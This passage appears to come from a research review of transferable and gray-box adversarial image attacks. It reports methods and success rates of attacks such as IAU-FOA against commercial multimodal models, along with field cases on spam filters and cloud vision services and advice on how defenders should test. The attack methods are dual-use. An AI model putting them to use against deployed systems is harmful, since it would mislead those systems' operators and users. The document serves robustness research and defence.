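*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on recent models. Its attack, IAU-FOA, extends the method of *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), a successor to M-Attack. IAU-FOA uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B.

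As well as matching a summary of each whole image, IAU-FOA matches details. It sorts each image's patch features into ten clusters and calculates the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every cluster $i$ of the altered image and every cluster $j$ of the target image. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to pair up two sets, then assigns a weight $P_{ij}$ to each pair. For each encoder, the loss is

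$$1-\cos(\text{whole images})\;+\;2\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(1-S_{ij})$$

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every cluster, even a patch of background with no counterpart. Jia and colleagues loosen this requirement for clusters without a good match. At each step they also average the gradients over five copies of the image that differ in brightness and colour balance.

The table gives success rates on 1,000 pairs of images at a limit of 16/255. Jia and colleagues used the same five surrogates for every attack. They tested the last five models in August 2026.

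| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not tested | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not tested | 29.6% | 59.6% |
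| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 55.3% | 81.2% |

In a smaller test, removing the brightness and colour changes lowered average success from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the matching of details lowered it to 69.2%. Colour changes evidently help when added to the other techniques, although Li and colleagues found them a poor replacement for cropping.

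M-Attack-V2 may be stronger than the table suggests, because choosing its own surrogates is part of the method. *Pushing the Frontier* reports success rates of 60 to 61% on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the hardest of its six commercial targets, but it follows M-Attack's test procedure, which has a looser criterion for success. Two other attacks had similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) improves on M-Attack-V2 by 10 to 12 points on two Claude models and also finds that reasoning modes remain vulnerable.

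### What counts as a success

In most of these studies, the target model describes both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They instructed GPT-4o to give scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but aren't highly similar, so an attack can count as a success even if the model doesn't name the right subject. They also reported M-Attack's results on 1,000 images at stricter thresholds.

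| Minimum score | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

A second measure gives similar results. Li and colleagues labelled the 100 target images by hand with keywords and had GPT-4o look for them in the descriptions. GPT-4o's own descriptions contained at least one keyword for 82% of the images but every keyword for only 13%. The attack therefore usually conveys part of the target image and seldom the whole scene. The loose threshold alone doesn't explain the successes, since AttackVLM scored only 0 to 2% on the same test.

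Jia and colleagues required a score of 0.5, so their results are comparable with the second row of the table. By that standard, M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 61.4% on GPT-4o to 28.5% on GPT-5.5, while on Anthropic's it rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models are therefore not always harder to fool, although some of the difference may come from the surrogates and target images, which also changed between the two tests.

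Results also depend on the choice of images. On the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used for their smaller tests, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% across six commercial models, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. M-Attack-V2 also did about 10 points better on the smaller set, so those pairs were probably easier. A difference of a few points between attacks tested on 100 images is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

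The perturbation limit of 16/255 is twice the usual 8/255. Wang and colleagues describe changes of that size as visible to the naked eye, though Li and colleagues consider their own perturbations hard to notice. At 8/255, M-Attack's success rate (by the 0.3 threshold) fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude. At 4/255, the rates for the same models were 26%, 11% and 1%. *Pushing the Frontier* reports that all the attacks it tested were still weak on the newest GPT models at 4/255.

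The images were also only 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than an ordinary photograph, so a service would have little reason to shrink them, which would remove part of the perturbation. Jia and colleagues tested other preprocessing without adapting the attack to it. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered IAU-FOA's average success from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. The most effective defence tested, a neural network that cleans the image, lowered it to 58.7%.

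The figures for commercial models apply to the services as they were when tested. The companies can replace a model or change its preprocessing without notice, and *Pushing the Frontier* warns that success rates may shift as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether such a shift comes from a new encoder, a different resizing method or a filter in front of the model.

### Evidence of weak transfer

Other experiments found much less transfer. In a later version of the InstructTA paper, M-Attack serves as a baseline and succeeds on only 0.2 to 1.7% of images against six open models, all older than GPT-4o, which it had often fooled. The smaller perturbation limit and stricter judge in this test probably explain part of the difference. The test also compared the models' answers with a fixed text, whereas Li and colleagues compared them with the model's own description of the target image.

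*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that image attacks generally fail to transfer between vision-language models because they act on internal representations, which differ from model to model. Its evidence comes from attacks with a different aim. The argument is compatible with M-Attack's results if encoders trained on similar pictures represent their content in similar ways. An attack aimed at this shared content could transfer even though one fitted to a particular model's internal representations does not.

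*Chain of Attack* (2024) found that larger vision-language models resisted transferred attacks better, and that making a model give a specific wrong description was much harder than making it give any wrong description. Larger models haven't shown the same advantage against stronger attacks. IAU-FOA succeeded on 82.1% of pairs with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 82.3% with the 72-billion-parameter version.

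### Replacing the encoder with a robust one

The encoder is a separate part, so an operator can harden it without retraining the language model. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes how this works with FARE, a hardened version of CLIP's image encoder. Adversarial training teaches FARE to give an altered image nearly the same features as the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. Because the language model still receives features like those it was trained on, the operator can replace the original encoder with FARE.

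Replacing an ordinary encoder with a hardened one can make the model less accurate. In examples from *AdPO* (2025), targeted attacks fully controlled an undefended LLaVA. With FARE the model resisted better but missed details or made small mistakes, and with TeCoA, an earlier hardened encoder, it did poorly even on clean images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that hardened CLIP models did worse than ordinary ones in most tests on natural variations in images. An operator whose users mostly send ordinary photographs may therefore lose more accuracy from a hardened encoder than from attacks. Attackers could also use the hardened encoders as surrogates, which neither M-Attack nor IAU-FOA did.

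## How realistic the gray-box attacker is

The argument for studying gray-box attacks is that most attackers have only partial knowledge of a target. Operators usually keep the finished weights on their own servers, but many start from a public backbone, prepare images with standard software and train on well-known data. If the argument is right, the most realistic experiments give the attacker the public parts and withhold the private ones.

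A gray-box attacker can be called realistic because people are likely to attack deployed systems this way, or because operators should test their systems against such an attacker. One can be true without the other, because how common an attack is doesn't determine how much it reveals about a system's weaknesses.

### Attacks on real products

The clearest field case is an attack on the spam filter in Proofpoint's email protection system, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. In 2019, researchers at the security company Silent Break Security collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them and used the copy to learn which emails the filter scored favourably. They then wrote emails that got past the live system, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which takes the case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID (2023),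 a database of AI failures, classifies the case as an adversarial example against a deployed system.

In this case, the researchers distilled a filter outside the laboratory without needing its weights, because anyone who could read the headers could see its scores. The catalogue lists the case as an exercise, so it shows that the method worked on a commercial product, but not that criminals use it.

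Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the copied model, MLX, is a spam detection engine that customers commonly use with a second scoring service. A surrogate for MLX therefore covers only part of such a filter. The flaw's official severity rating was low, at 3.7 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634*, a copy of the entry in the public register of security flaws, lists a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The rating thus reflects the leak of the scores but not any malicious emails that the leak might help to deliver.

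Android apps provide evidence about shared backbones. In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen examined the models inside hundreds of apps from Google Play. Many of the models resembled one another, and fine-tuned versions of public models were common. For each of ten apps, they then found the most similar model on TensorFlow Hub, a public repository, and used it to compute adversarial examples that fooled the app.

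The study supports one half of the argument for realism, since app developers do reuse public models and attackers can exploit the resemblance. It weakens the other half because the developers had not hidden their weights. An app that runs a model on the phone has to contain it, and Huang and colleagues could extract most models with ordinary reverse-engineering tools. The attackers already had the target model and used the public one as a convenient surrogate.

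More recent field evidence also comes from researchers. In 2025, for example, Trail of Bits disclosed image-scaling attacks that worked on several commercial assistants once the researchers had identified how each one shrank its images.

### Transfer to four cloud services

Cloud services hide their models much better than phone apps do. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested ordinary surrogates against image recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). The companies had trained these models themselves, whereas in the 2016 attack on hosted classifiers the researchers had supplied the targets' training data. The attackers knew neither the architecture nor the data, and they didn't use the services' answers to improve their surrogates. By most definitions this is a black-box attack, and it shows how far an attacker gets by guessing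 at the public parts.

For object recognition, Mao and colleagues trained surrogates on ten ImageNet categories with about 500 photographs each. They varied the network, whether it started from public pre-trained weights, and whether its training data included augmented or adversarial images. Combining these surrogates with nine attacks gave 180 settings. They applied each setting to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images. A second set of experiments tested whether three of the services could still tell men from women in photographs of faces.

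The perturbation limit was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255), three times the common limit. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that people could see mild noise, and they describe the experiments as a stress test.

Deciding what counts as a successful attack was difficult because each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. AWS labeled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), which should not count as an error. Mao and colleagues therefore compiled a list of acceptable labels for every category and ignored labels with low scores. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. They also recorded a match if the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if a correct label also appeared.

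The first two columns of figures average over all settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate experiment with random noise.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's label | Misclassified after random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

An attacker who picked a setting at random would have fooled Google's service on nearly one image in four and Aliyun's on about one in sixteen. These rates include any images that the service would have misclassified even without the attack. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the companies by these figures, because the lists of acceptable labels and the score thresholds affect the results.

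A well-chosen setting did much better. According to the summed estimates in Mao and colleagues' statistical model for VGG surrogates, a single-step attack computed on a pre-trained VGG-16 would have caused errors on about 45% of images for Google, 42% for Baidu, 30% for Aliyun and 29% for AWS. But a real attacker would first have to find that combination of attack and surrogate, probably by trying several on the service.

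#### Where the laboratory was a poor guide

Several results differ from those of laboratory experiments. The surrogate's training hardly mattered, although it made a large difference in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. For object recognition, the choice of service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the surrogate's pre-training and training data raised this to 65.6%, and adding the attack algorithm raised it to 89.9%.

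The single-step attack also did about 7 percentage points better than PGD, although PGD is much stronger when the attacker has the target's weights. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks which exploit the surrogate in more detail are less likely to transfer. A simpler explanation is that the single-step attack changes the image more. With a per-pixel limit $\epsilon$ and $n$ pixel values, the greatest possible Euclidean length of a perturbation is

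$$\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

and an attack reaches it only by moving every value to the limit. The single-step attack does this by design, apart from pixels that are already nearly black or white. PGD often moves a pixel up in one step and down in another, so many pixels end up short of the limit. Across the attacks, misclassification had a correlation of more than 0.8 with Euclidean length but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel.

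Mao and colleagues tested this by randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 0.1, and redrawing the noise until it fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. They used no gradients, yet the noise caused more errors than the average attack on every service (last column of the table). The other attacks may therefore have succeeded partly by degrading the image, rather than by using information from the surrogate about the target. But the researchers still used the surrogate to select the noise, which may have favoured photographs that were hard to classify anyway. Testing the services with unselected noise would show how much that selection contributed.

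Pre-trained surrogates were about 5% more accurate than those trained from scratch, but their effect on attacks was mixed. For object recognition, they lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. For faces, they raised both rates. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between surrogate and target is hard to define. If these services had run on common public backbones, surrogates with public weights should have had a clear advantage. Large cloud companies can train on their own data, and Amazon says it has access to billions of images a day, so the argument for realism probably fits smaller operators better.

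Two other disagreements are less serious than they look. Demontis and colleagues recommended simple surrogates, whereas Mao and colleagues found that VGG-16 transferred better than both shallower and deeper versions of the same network. These findings concern different kinds of simplicity, because Demontis and colleagues varied how strongly they regularised a model, while Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers. Mao and colleagues also dispute the claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer, because the matching rates are clearly above zero. However, a match only requires the surrogate's mistaken label to appear somewhere in the service's list of labels, and in most settings the attacker had not chosen that label in advance.

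The services may have changed in the more than four years since then. Jia and colleagues' 2026 attack succeeded on more than half of the image pairs for every commercial vision-language model they tested, with a smaller perturbation. The criteria for success differ, but one possible reason for the higher rates is that today's commercial image encoders resemble public ones more closely than the cloud classifiers of 2022 did.

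### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues doubt that real attackers work this way. Their 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argues that people who evade machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In one case study, the attackers made phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The pages that caused trouble for a commercial detector showed the company's logo with simple changes, such as blurring or cropping.

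Drawing on this work, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) write in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, that attackers prefer methods that need few resources and are easy to automate, and that attacks should be compared by the total effort they take. By that measure, a surrogate often isn't worthwhile. A phisher who blurs a logo needs no knowledge of the detector, loses little if the page fails and can try another within minutes. The phisher also has to get past the whole system, including any checks that don't use machine learning, and fooling the model may not be the easiest way to do that. The random-noise results in Mao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that crude changes can compete with calculated ones.

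This is strong evidence about common attacks, but weaker evidence about rare and careful ones. Investigators can only study attacks that someone noticed, and they can't tell from an image how its maker computed the changes. The effort an attack requires also changes. Attacking the features of a public backbone takes no queries and no training, and someone who runs another person's attack program doesn't need to understand gradients. An attacker who expects a large reward from a single success, such as getting past a face recognition system, has more reason to make the effort than someone sending spam.

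### When missing knowledge protects the target

Gray-box attackers can also fail because they lack a crucial fact. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) report such a case in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, so an attacker can try to shift the average prediction or change the model's uncertainty.

In one experiment, the target was a linear regression with two inputs, trained on artificial data. The gray-box attacker had different training data from the same source and a different prior (initial assumptions about the coefficients). Its attacks on the average prediction worked about as well as white-box attacks up to a perturbation of 0.3, and clearly less well beyond that. When the attacker tried to quadruple the variance of the prediction without changing its average, no attack succeeded at any perturbation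 size.

The mathematics of the model suggests why. For an input $x$, the average prediction and its variance are

$$\text{mean} = x^\top \mu_n, \qquad \text{variance} = x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x + \sigma^2$$

where $\mu_n$ contains the estimated coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is random noise that the attacker can't influence. Two reasonable samples from the same source give similar coefficients, so an attacker with other data still knows roughly which way to push the average. A white-box attacker can reach the target value exactly at a perturbation of about 0.3, and from then on the gray-box attacker's small errors in the coefficients become visible.

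The matrix $\Lambda_n$ measures how well the training data cover each direction. To raise the variance, the attacker must move the input to a region where the target had little data, and another data set may have gaps in different places. The effect is largest for small data sets, and the corresponding white-box experiment used only ten training points. With 1,000 points and unrelated inputs, even a white-box attacker could barely change the uncertainty, because almost all of it came from $\sigma^2$.

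Arce and colleagues take the result as a sign that secrecy can help, but their experiments on real data show less protection. The target model in those experiments was a small Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker tried to raise the wine's estimated market value from about 1.4 to 3 by altering the measurements. The table shows how far the estimate remained from 3 at a perturbation of 0.5.

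| What the attacker lacked | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| The network's architecture | Almost none, as in the white-box attack |
| The four least informative measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most informative measurements | 1.36 |

Not knowing the architecture made almost no difference. The paper describes the attacker in the last row as still reasonably effective, but that attacker covered only about 15% of the roughly 1.6 between the starting value and the target. An operator would get the most protection here from hiding which measurements matter, and almost none from hiding the network's design.

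Even the complete failure in the first experiment may overstate the protection, because the attacker relied on a single substitute model. Arce and colleagues describe a better approach, in which the attacker lists $K$ candidate models, gives each a probability $\pi_i$ and attacks their weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x') = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p_i(y \mid x')$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of candidate $i$ for the altered input $x'$. An attacker who can query the target can update the probabilities after each answer. This combines an ensemble of surrogates with identifying the target, so the attacker doesn't have to commit to one guess.

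#### Overloading a chain of models

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a larger loss. Their attack makes a system do too much computation. Many systems chain several models together. In a traffic camera, for example, a detector finds people and cars, then sends each person to a face recogniser and each car to a number-plate reader. In one version, the plate reader needs about 32 times as much computation per object as the face recogniser, so an attacker can overload the system by making the detector report hundreds of cars that don't exist.

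The gray-box attacker in this study knows how the models are connected and can observe each model's inputs, outputs and running time, but has no access to weights or gradients. Li and colleagues computed the images on one object detector, YOLOv5m, and tried them on systems built around two related detectors. The images increased computation by a factor of 3.6 to 58, compared with 329 to 2,407 when the attacker had the target's own gradients. The detectors were not all the same size, so the comparison is rough, but in each of the five systems the increase was at least 40 times smaller without the target's gradients.

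In some cases the gray-box attack caused no delay. A system modelled on missing-child alerts normally took about five seconds per image, but took less than four under the attack, even though it did more computation. Most of its running time goes to a language model at the end of the chain, and extra detections add little to that time.

Knowing the layout of the system was useful in itself. On the traffic system, a white-box attack aimed at cars, the path that required the most computation, increased computation by a factor of 983. The same method increased it by a factor of 412 when it didn't choose a path, and by only 336 when it aimed at people. On a wildlife camera, choosing the path added just 6%, because the detector already tended to report the animal whose follow-up processing required the most computation.

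Li and colleagues admit that a gray-box attacker can't separately observe how many objects the detector finds and how many the system passes on, only the combined result. They also say that the five systems' untrained weights limit any conclusion that depends on accuracy. They built another system from trained models to address this, but the gray-box figures come from the original five.

Li and colleagues also make a generous assumption about access, since an outsider can normally send images only to the front of a system and can't watch each model inside it. They argue that an attacker can look up the models' relative cost in public specifications without probing anything, but the attacker would still need to know which models the operator uses and how they are connected.

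### What defenders should test against

A defender may have good reasons to assume an attacker who knows more than a gray-box attacker, even if gray-box attackers are common and often fail. Auguste Kerckhoffs made the classic argument in the nineteenth century when he wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies his principle to machine learning. A defence that works only while it is secret can fail suddenly and for every user at once, because employees leave, servers get hacked and researchers publish their methods.

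The guide allows secrets if the operator can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A password meets the first condition because changing it takes a minute. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input can meet both, as long as the defence still works against someone who knows how it draws them.

Most of the secrets that hinder gray-box attackers fail at least one condition. An operator can replace a backbone only by rebuilding the model, and an attacker can often identify the backbone with a few hundred queries. Preprocessing is easier to change, but an attacker can discover it through queries too. A head's weights take little compute to retrain, but an attacker with similar data can train a good substitute. The private tokens that Pulfer and colleagues added to DINOv2 look more promising because an operator could train new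 ones without changing the backbone, but it is an open question whether an attacker could discover them through queries.

However, white-box PGD fools almost every undefended model, so full-knowledge tests don't show an operator which of two ordinary models is safer in practice, or whether hiding the scores is worth the inconvenience to customers. In the SHIELD experiments, accuracy under attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew, and a white-box test measures only the worst case. An operator who can't afford adversarial training, or can't accept the resulting loss of accuracy, still has to decide what to hide and how many queries to allow.

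Gray-box tests can also reveal errors in white-box ones, because a white-box attack alone overstates the robustness of a model whose gradients are misleading.

The choice of attacker should therefore depend on the purpose of the test. To support a claim that a model is robust, testers should assume an attacker with full knowledge and run surrogate attacks as a check. To measure how much a secret contributes to the defense, they should compare the same attack with and without it, and treat the difference as protection that lasts until the secret leaks. To estimate next month's fraud losses, they should probably start with simple tricks such as blurred logos.

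### Saying exactly what the attacker knows

These comparisons work only if the studies make clear what the attacker knows. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks labeled "black-box" and sorted them by four properties: whether the attacker can query the target, how much information the target's answers contain, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's, and how much data the attacker has. They note separately whether the attacker has a pre-trained surrogate, since someone who downloads a model trained on the right data benefits from that data without having it.

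Suya and colleagues' grid has 24 combinations, and they found no attacks for half of them. These 12 include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all. They think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect loosely related pictures from the internet, while few people can sample from a company's private collection. Commercial services commonly return scores for just the top few labels, but only one attack was designed for that setting.

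Ignoring differences in what attackers have access to can reverse a ranking of attacks. An earlier study introduced the ODS-RGF attack and reported that it needed far fewer queries than Square Attack. But ODS-RGF used four surrogate models, while Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried adversarial examples computed on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed.

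| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after surrogates | Yes | 100% | 117 |

When both methods had the same knowledge, the supposedly weaker one needed less than a tenth as many queries. The original comparison had mostly measured the value of having surrogates.

More information doesn't always produce a better attack either. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that returns its top label with a score. The adapted version beat the existing attack for this setting but mostly lost to an attack that used only the label. An operator who measured the risk of showing scores using only the two attacks that use the score would have underestimated what an attacker could do.

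Attacks can also differ greatly in how long each step takes, which is easy to overlook because researchers often run them all for the same number of steps. In a targeted test, the MIDI-FGSM attack succeeded on less than 20% of images after the usual 40 steps and on nearly 80% when it ran longer, which still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. But an attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The images fooled the surrogates almost at once, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one hardened target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the attack was still improving on the surrogates.

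The four properties leave out the target's backbone, its preprocessing and how the operator fine-tuned it, all of which matter to a gray-box attacker. The notation of Arakelyan and colleagues includes the backbone and the fine-tuning but omits queries and preprocessing. A plain sentence can cover all of them. For the main attack by Musso and colleagues on detectors of synthetic images, it could be: "The attacker knows the backbone, the preprocessing, the task and the training images, doesn't know the weights of the head, and sends the target no queries before the attack."
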